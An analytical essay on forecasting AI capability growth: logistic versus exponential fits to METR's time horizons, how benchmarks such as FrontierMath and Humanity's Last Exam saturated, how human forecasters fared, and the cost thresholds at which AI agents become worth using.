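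Some epidemiologists have suggested that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. A 60 percent success rate is already past that point. Sandberg and colleagues would trust the rule only if the ceiling is estimated from independent evidence, and even then they think the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

### How far forecasts miss before and after the bend

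In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues sampled five points before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The true values at these points ran from 0.007 to 0.27. The researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, estimated the ceiling from the five points, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct one.

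Those averages look better than they are. Before seeing any data, the researchers assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and the middle of that range, 1, happens to be the right answer. They also warn that a single trial is far more uncertain than the averages suggest, and a forecaster has only one trial to work from.

The date of the inflection point is no easier to estimate. In a simulated epidemic, logistic curves fitted day by day gave an estimate that kept moving later with the date of the forecast, until the real inflection point arrived around day 20. A forecaster using this method would have predicted almost every day that the epidemic was about to slow.

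Real forecasts have also been too low. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that total.

Estimates improve quickly once a curve has passed its turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied an S-curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, whose second wave reached its turning point on 24 May. Using data up to 25 May, the method estimated an eventual total of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271. By 2 June it had settled at about 250, and by 6 June it was 249, just outside the first interval. The method could not detect turning points until 5 to 10 days after they happened.

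Sandberg and colleagues first advise against forecasting this way at all. Since people often have to decide anyway, they suggest using whatever is known about the cause of the growth. Without such knowledge, early estimates of a ceiling tend toward about twice the current level, and a forecaster should usually treat both the estimated ceiling and the estimated date of the bend as lower limits. If growth slows late and suddenly, though, the estimated ceiling may be too high.

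### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50 percent time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as leading when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted the same kind of curve but found an inflection point far in the future.

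They do not give a figure for their curve's ceiling, but it is easy to estimate. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's horizons were 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, according to tdo, so the curve was probably near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

They also proposed an explanation. In their view, developers first improved the base models by adding data and size, and those gains flattened. Training models to reason then started a second S-curve that kept overall progress going. They write the horizon h as

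h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b is the base model's ability, r is its reasoning ability (zero for models without reasoning training), and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. With logistic curves for both b and r, they found that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

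They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons. The sizes of these errors imply that they measured horizons in minutes, so the square root of each error gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
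| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows that this comparison is unreliable evidence for flattening. If γ₂ is close to zero, the formula with two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the three two-part models to success rates on tasks, while the table gives their errors in predicting horizons. They acknowledge that comparing curves fitted by different criteria isn't fair, and that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's.

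The paper also proves a theorem about the product of n logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at n times the rate of a single curve. At each inflection point, the growth rate falls by roughly the rate of one curve. After the last, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. With two curves, the product therefore grows at about twice the rate of a single curve at first, then at about the same rate, then at a rate close to zero.

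In this version, growth can slow but never speed up, because the growth rate of every logistic curve falls from the start. But METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. Growth can speed up in the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted, because its reasoning part starts from zero, but their theorem does not cover that formula. In both versions, the eventual plateau follows from the assumption that nobody adds another curve.

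### Minutes or logarithms

The two sides disagree partly because METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their single logistic curve to the horizons themselves. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Suppose a curve predicts 2 minutes for GPT-2, which is 60 times too long, and misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by 10 percent. The GPT-2 error counts far more in a fit to the logarithms, but it counts less in a fit to the horizons themselves, because it is only about 2 minutes and the other error is about 16.

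When errors are measured in minutes, the sixtyfold error for GPT-2 has a square of about 4, while the 10 percent error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a square of about 262. A fitting program would therefore give much more weight to the 10 percent error. In logarithms, the squared errors are about 17 and 0.01, so the program would give much more weight to the sixtyfold error.

Fitting in minutes makes the result depend almost entirely on the handful of models from 2025. The total squared error of METR's exponential over all 15 models is about 5,100, and a 71-minute miss on a single recent model would produce that much by itself. The logistic curve's typical miss of 5 minutes is longer than GPT-4's whole horizon and far longer than GPT-2's.

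Both choices are defensible. Giving recent models more weight makes sense for predicting next year's horizon, and growth did slow between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Horizons went from 92 to 162 minutes, a doubling time of almost nine months. But seven months of slower growth is weak evidence of a ceiling. Using logarithms has a different drawback, because a straight line fitted to seven years of data shifts slowly after a real change at the end. METR gives the identification problem as its reason for rejecting a logistic fit. When the data cover only the left side of a curve, small changes in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

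### What later models scored

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for it. That was well above the implied ceiling of about 200 minutes, although the estimate's wide interval still included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview had a still longer horizon in spring. The task set changed in January, so these comparisons are inexact, but the single logistic curve clearly failed.

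The exponential also did badly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives about 3.5 hours in February 2026, not much more than the logistic curve's 3. The exponential would have reached 12 hours about a year late, and the logistic curve never would have. A METR employee who relied on the exponential trend made a similar mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her forecasts from a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

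The two-part forecast is harder to judge because it flattens only after July 2026. It was also too low by spring, when it was still close to METR's exponential. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues shows no plateau, but a few months of data are only a weak test of the forecast.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either view. The later scores support their claim about fragility, since the old exponential forecast also missed, but not the abstract's stronger statement that the data fail to support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons".

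### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put the paper at the top of a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. In his other examples, the World Energy Outlook forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing, and the United Nations repeatedly predicted that countries' falling birth rates would soon flatten, but most kept falling. Alexander accepts that all exponential growth ends, but sees no reason to expect it to end at the moment someone analyses it.

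He chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they cannot show how often forecasters predict a bend too early. Forecasters can also miss a bend that occurs, as Marchetti's energy data showed. Still, these cases are consistent with the simulations, in which the estimated bend stayed close to the present.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, which says that it will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let t be its age and u the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its total life is t/u, so it ends within the next s years if u is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

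1 − t/(t + s).

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. There is an even chance that it lasts at least another seven years. (He calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The average under this rule is infinite.)

The estimated chance of the trend ending within two years depends heavily on its start date. If the trend began in 2017, which is Alexander's date for OpenAI's first GPT model, the chance is 18 percent. But Alexander also says that a trend's age should be counted from its last change, and METR's doubling time shortened in 2024. For a two-year-old trend, the chance is 50 percent. The trend could also end by accelerating again, as in 2024, so these figures are not the chance of a plateau alone.

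A forecaster who uses the fast doubling time should also use the age of the fast trend. That trend is younger than the whole series, so it is less likely to last until its forecasts come due, even though they are shorter. With its doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecasts for going from 60 to 99 percent were 20 and 37 months. A two-year-old trend has a 55 percent chance of lasting another 20 months and a 39 percent chance of lasting another 37. With the whole series' doubling time of 196 days, the forecasts were 37 and 67 months. A seven-year-old trend has a 69 percent chance of lasting another 37 months and a 56 percent chance of lasting another 67.

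The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about a trend when it has become impressive. Sandberg and colleagues say the rule can be applied to the date of an inflection point if the starting date is known, but they advise caution and cite published criticism of the rule. Alexander himself asks what the underlying probability distribution could mean for AI, and he offers the rule only to people who reject every model of what drives progress.

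### Extrapolation and the need for new inventions

In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser argued for simply extending the trend. He compared reactions to AI with the early weeks of COVID-19, when many people dismissed the pandemic even though its growth already showed what was coming. Similarly, he argued, people see today's models make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the work, even though METR's horizons had grown steadily for years. He also cited GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, as evidence that progress extended beyond software. He thought it would be surprising if such consistent improvement suddenly stopped, and he expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

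The prediction came true early on METR's tasks, with Opus 4.6 in February, but only at a 50 percent success rate. A trend can also continue on a benchmark while performance on other work remains at a different level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolated 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The central estimate from that data was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

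Schrittwieser argues from the record of steady growth, which Ge and colleagues accept but interpret differently. If growth stayed steady because new inventions took over as gains from older ones flattened, then extending the line means predicting more inventions. Ge and colleagues agree that such inventions have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees the next one. Aircraft speed records likewise depended on a series of new engines, and stopped rising when nobody built the next kind.

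The history of time horizons is too short to show where the trend will flatten. In Ge and colleagues' account, the source of progress has changed only once, from larger base models to reasoning. One change is too few to estimate how often the next invention arrives in time to keep the trend going. The trend may instead have come from many small improvements, in which case the lack of any one invention would not end it.

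### What knowledge of causes adds

Knowing what drives growth can help predict when it will slow, before the slowdown appears in the data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Case counts alone were not enough to predict the turning point, when new cases would start to fall. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall to a low level from May each year, so the turning point was likely to come before May 2016. Setting the turning point near its true date also improved the estimate of the outbreak's final size.

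Money may be the easiest limit to see in AI. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and that cost tripled every year, it would reach $100 billion in a little over four years and $1 trillion in a little over six. Hardly anyone could pay that, so spending growth would have to slow by then, whatever the curve of past scores looked like. Progress might slow earlier for other reasons, or continue if researchers found cheaper methods.

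The allocation of compute can also indicate when progress will slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent growth in horizons, roughly tenfold a year, to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. If this training started at 1 percent of all compute and its share grew tenfold a year, it would use all the compute after two years and could then grow only as fast as total compute. The post therefore predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

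Data are harder to assess. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data when the old supply runs short, and that nobody knows how long this can continue.

A trend can also speed up. Researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. A curve fitted to scores from before October 2025 could not have included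 this acceleration.

The researchers also looked for obstacles that could slow progress. They saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and they said they had no confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can hardly check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The researchers had access to that evidence but looked only 12 months ahead, and the shorter of the two forecasts for going from 60 to 99 percent requires the trend to continue for 20 months.

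## How AI benchmarks moved after the middle, and how forecasts fared

Several AI benchmarks have gone from middling scores to 80 or 90 percent since 2025, so a forecaster can now compare what the earlier scores implied with what happened.

One of them is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 2 percent at the start of 2025, or 24 percent once OpenAI's o3 had appeared, and 40.7 percent by the end of the year. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the main problems (Tiers 1 to 3) and 88 percent on the hardest (Tier 4), according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Todd (2026) gives a score of 94 percent for September in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

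Scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions from hundreds of subjects, have risen more slowly. When it launched in January 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3 percent (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026). xAI reported 44.4 percent for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 (There's AI For That, *Humanity's Last Exam*), and the record on 12 February 2026 was 48.4 percent (Live Science, 2026). By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview led LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* with 64.7 percent.

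| Benchmark | First above 50% | First above 80% | First above 90% | What changed along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, main problems | First half of 2026 | By June 2026 | By September 2026 | Problems corrected in June 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | Not by June 2026 | Problems corrected in June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Before August 2025 | By February 2026 | Spring 2026 | Models had seen some answers |
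| Humanity's Last Exam | February to May 2026 | Not by June 2026 | Not by June 2026 | 500 questions removed in April 2025; testing conditions vary |

### What the earlier scores would have predicted

Any two of these scores are enough to make a logistic forecast, using the same steps as for AISI's self-replication tests. The forecasts in the next table use a ceiling of 100 percent. The 2 percent for SWE-bench comes from the original benchmark in late 2023, and the later scores come from SWE-bench Verified.

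| Benchmark | Scores used | Months between them | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% and 40.7% | 12 | 89% in September 2026 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 24% and 40.7% | 12 | 54% in September 2026 | 94% |
| SWE-bench | 2% and 74.9% | 22 | 95% in April 2026 | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench | 74.9% and 80.9% | 6 | 83% in April 2026 | 93.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% and 48.4% | 12.5 | 62% in May 2026 | 64.7% |
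| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% and 44.4% | 5.5 | 93% in February 2026 | 48.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% and 48.4% | 7 | 50% in May 2026 | 64.7% |

The forecasts that start from a benchmark's launch score and span at least a year are off by five points or less. The three that span seven months or less are off by 11 to 45 points, some too high and others too low. Records tend to arrive in jumps, so the change between two scores close together in time depends mostly on whether a jump occurred between them. On HLE, the log-odds of the record score rose by 0.40 a month until July 2025, then 0.02 a month until February 2026, and then 0.22 a month until May.

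A forecast over a long span can still be far off if it starts at a bad point. The forecast from o3's 24 percent on FrontierMath covers a full year but begins just after a jump, and it is 40 points too low. Even the good SWE-bench forecast would have looked wrong two months earlier, when it implied 92 percent and the best model scored 80.9 percent. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and changes in the task sets and testing conditions may have made some of the forecasts more accurate by luck.

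FrontierMath scores rose by 0.37 log-odds units a month between the end of 2025 and September 2026. At that pace, going from 60 to 99 percent would take 11 months. It would take 20 months at SWE-bench Verified's pace from August 2025 to spring 2026, and 22 at HLE's average pace since its launch. All three estimates are shorter than the 30 months based on AISI's scores, but the highest score used in them is 94 percent, so the last few points are still extrapolated.

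### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

HLE shows how badly a change in testing conditions can distort a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6 percent about ten days after the test's launch, while o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had scored roughly 9 percent. A logistic curve through o1's score and the agent's would have reached 90 percent before the end of February 2025. But the gain came from a one-time change in method, because the agent spent 5 to 30 minutes on each piece of research, while the earlier models had simply answered the questions.

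The test's ceiling is a harder problem, because some official answers may be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an original set of 3,000 questions, kept only if leading models failed them. That filter makes the test hard, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, since a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, that models never match those answers, and that they solve 85 percent of the sound questions. All 50 faulty questions pass the filter, along with about 143 sound ones, so about 26 percent of the finished test is faulty.

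Reviewers could have caught many such errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In April 2025 the organisers cut the test to 2,500 questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that they removed errors the public had found and questions that a web search could easily answer, and that models' scores hardly changed.

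Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, checked 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published papers directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation.

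*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole test. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, used two independent groups of experts to repair 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many repairs changed only the explanation of an answer, and explanations do not affect scores.

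Their results allow an estimate of how many errors did affect scores. The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score by 9.95 points on all text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those whose question or answer had changed. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 9.95 / 38.04, or 26 percent, of the total. The same division gives 24 to 29 percent for the other models.

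Some of the changed questions could be passed before they were corrected. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 20 percent of them before the corrections and 50 percent afterwards, so it originally received credit for roughly two in five of the questions it could solve. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share was about one in six. At those rates, a model that could answer everything would score between 78 and 84 percent on the original test. If a third of the 689 unsettled questions were also impossible to pass, that maximum would be about nine points lower.

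GPT-5.2 also scored higher on the corrected questions, at 52 percent, than on the rest, where its score works out to about 40 percent. The filter would be expected to have this effect, since some easy questions would have survived it only because their official answers were wrong. The gap could also arise because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help check the corrections, which could have pulled the new answers toward the ones models tend to give.

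The forecast depends heavily on the ceiling. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, measured 53.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The table extends two logistic curves from o1's 8.3 percent through that score.

| Date | Score with a ceiling of 100% | Score with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
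| December 2026 | 74% | 68% |
| June 2027 | 88% | 75% |
| June 2028 | 98% | 79% |

The curve with a ceiling of 100 percent reaches 90 percent in July 2027 and 99 percent in November 2028, while the curve with a ceiling of 80 percent reaches neither. In December 2026 the two curves are only six points apart, which is less than the gap between testers, so a forecaster would need scores from a single tester to tell them apart. For example, the best score in Artificial Analysis's tests was 53.3 percent, 11 points below the 64.7 percent that LLM Stats had listed for an earlier Anthropic model. Running new models on the corrected questions as well would help tell the curves apart sooner. If scores on the original test flatten while scores on the corrected questions keep rising, the original test's wrong answers are responsible.

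### How many benchmarks are saturated

Benchmarks with well-known histories may be unusual. Akhtar and colleagues scored 60 benchmarks on their saturation index, which rises toward 1 as the scores of the five best models become hard to tell apart. Twenty-nine scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

The share depends heavily on how they measure noise. The usual standard error for a success rate s on n questions is √(s(1 − s) / n). They replaced n with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. On a benchmark of 500 questions where the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 85, their formula gives an index of 0.77, which they class as high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.003. When they applied the usual formula to their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks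 stayed in the same saturation class, out of five classes. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5 percent of those more than five years old compared with 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were analyzed together.

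The other consistent predictor was test set size, and larger sets were less saturated. This partly follows from how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce noise and make the same gap between models count for more. But size also matters in practice because small tests stop distinguishing good models sooner.

Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference in saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, though, which left fewer of similar age to compare and weakens the comparison.

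The modest effect of age is the most useful result for forecasting a score. Nearly half of the benchmarks more than five years old still separated the top models, which suggests that not every benchmark is finished within a couple of years. Scores on these older benchmarks may still be high, because a large test can easily separate a model at 90 percent from one at 98 percent.

### Do famous benchmarks move faster than other tasks?

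AI companies want good scores on the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at, and they can train models on similar problems. If companies worked hardest on the famous benchmarks, how fast scores rose on them is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks that nobody has singled out.

Even without such training, picking benchmarks because they saturated would make progress look too fast. Suppose that scores rise by an average of 0.15 units of log-odds a month, and that the rate varies between benchmarks along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical benchmark takes 28 months to go from 60 to 99 percent. The fastest tenth gain 0.24 a month on average and take about 18 months. Someone who knew only the fastest tenth would expect a typical benchmark to reach 99 percent ten months too early.

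Some evidence suggests that benchmark progress has run ahead of other kinds. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published an analysis of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. If benchmark scores were a good proxy for these other measures, the errors should have gone in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND drafted mainly by language models, also lists optimisation pressure among the reasons leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

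Akhtar and colleagues found less support for the idea. After accounting for age, they found that benchmarks with more citations or more appearances in AI companies' reports were not significantly more saturated. But most of the benchmarks had qualified for the study by appearing in at least five such reports, so almost all were already well known. Comparing them with each other provides little evidence about obscure tasks.

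Mathematics is the best example of benchmark progress carrying over to original research. Todd had expected a larger gap between such research and difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. By October 2026, he writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, whose answers could not have been in any training data. He notes that nobody had yet formally validated the most famous result, a claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematics may be unusually favourable, though, because a computer can often check a proof, which makes it easier to train on new problems. It is weak evidence about work whose results are harder to check.

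HLE is a counterexample to both views. It was among the best-known tests in the field from its first weeks, yet its record score rose by only four points between July 2025 and February 2026.

### Forecasters who were too slow, and some who were not

Human forecasters can use more than a curve, and many predicted 2025 well. Epoch AI compared a survey's median predictions with the year-end results.

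| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | – | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified. The clear failure was Cybench, where the forecast missed by about one unit on the log-odds scale. That is equivalent to seven months of progress at the pace of AISI's self-replication scores.

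HLE's creators made one of the few forecasts that slightly overestimated the pace of progress. They wrote at the launch that models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025, but Live Science reported a record of 48.4 percent the following February. They had only called this plausible, so the forecast was hardly a mistake.

Progress was much faster than later forecasts implied. In August 2025 Todd joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) about AI. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted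 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group on the panel. Models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

Todd's two FrontierMath forecasts imply that log-odds would rise by about 0.09 units a month between 2026 and 2030, but they actually rose about four times as fast. He was wrong about both the curve's level and how fast it would rise from the middle, and the second error matters more for a system at 60 percent.

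He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he did not know whether this would last, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. The two steps are indeed similar in log-odds, at 0.71 and 0.81 units, while going from 10 to 12 percent is a step of only 0.20.

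Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that advances those leaders predicted within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

The timing of Todd's review favours that conclusion. In October 2026, a score could already have passed a forecast for the end of the year, proving it too slow, but no such forecast could be proved too fast until the year ended. Todd avoids part of this problem by judging some forecasts to be on track, and the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for timing to explain. Still, errors in each direction can't be counted fairly until the forecasts come due. His own formal forecasts are also a small sample, with three results within his stated ranges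 and two far above them.

Superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the other groups on at least one question. FRI also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2026 FRI announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This falls short of beating them, but it suggests that even the superforecasters' 2028 estimate may have been too late.

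Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objects that FRI compares steadily improving AI systems with a human baseline that has not changed since 2024, and that the statistical adjustment linking the two gets less reliable every month. The first objection matters little for checking the forecast, since the panel was asked about the same 2024 baseline. The second matters more, because a small error in the adjustment could change the finding on whether the systems have caught up.

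Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, decided within a month that her forecast was too low. On 14 January 2026, she predicted METR's 50 percent time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She gave an 80 percent chance that it would be above 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above 40. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about half her median.

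She did not rely on that noisy estimate alone. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early February, they would reach about 96 hours by the end of December, close to her revised guess and far beyond the top of her original range.

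Her original range was also too narrow for the quality of the data. She gave a 60 percent chance that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours, a range spanning a factor of 2.7. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 60 percent interval for that model would span a factor of about 3. Her range for a future system was therefore slightly narrower than the equivalent range for a model METR had already tested.

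## From a benchmark score to dependable work

People will use an AI system for a job once it costs less than the alternative. The success rate at which that happens depends on who checks the work and how much damage a mistake does. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict when a system will score 90 percent on a benchmark and still not know when people will rely on it.

### The practical threshold as a matter of cost

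Suppose that a person does a task for $100, an agent attempts it for $5, and checking the result costs $20. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, the expected cost at success rate p is

5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 100.

At a 60 percent success rate this comes to $65, so the agent already saves about a third of the cost. It breaks even at 25 percent.

If nobody checks the work and each failure causes $1,000 of damage, the expected cost per task is $5 + (1 − p) × $1,000, where p is the agent's success rate. The agent is then cheaper than the person only if its success rate is above 90.5 percent. At 60 percent, it costs $405 per task.

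Most real checking falls between these cases. If the checker misses one failure in ten, a failure costs $190 on average (0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000), and the practical threshold rises from 25 to 60.5 percent. An agent with a 60 percent success rate then costs $101 per task, slightly more than the person does.

| Success rate | Every failure caught | One failure in ten missed | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
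| 25% | $100 | $168 | $755 |
| 60% | $65 | $101 | $405 |
| 90% | $35 | $44 | $105 |
| 95% | $30 | $35 | $55 |
| 99% | $26 | $27 | $15 |
| 99.9% | $25 | $25 | $6 |

With perfect checking, raising the agent's success rate from 90 to 99 percent saves only $9 per task, because the agent and the checker cost $25 however good the agent is. The larger saving comes from dropping the checks, which in this example saves money once the success rate is above 97.8 percent. An employer might therefore start using an agent long before it reaches 60 percent, but stop checking its work only when it is close to 98 percent.

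The success rate an agent needs to work unchecked depends on how much damage a failure causes and how often people fail at the same work. It is 90.5 percent when a failure costs $1,000, 99.05 percent at $10,000 and 99.905 percent at $100,000, so each tenfold increase in damage cuts the acceptable failure rate to a tenth. If a person makes the same $1,000 mistake on 2 percent of tasks, the person costs $120 per task on average, including the damage, and the agent needs a success rate of only 88.5 percent.

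A failed attempt may also be worth something. Suppose spending $10 to correct each failure fixes half of them, and a person redoes the rest. With perfect checking, the cost at a 60 percent success rate falls from $65 to $49.

### Measuring when an agent is cheaper

METR has tried to measure such a threshold directly. Its "expenditure horizon," described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the costs of running the agent, computing power for experiments, and human working time.

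METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, contestants made 82 recorded improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates to conclude that each 1 percent gain in speed took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor at $150 an hour. It called this figure very uncertain.

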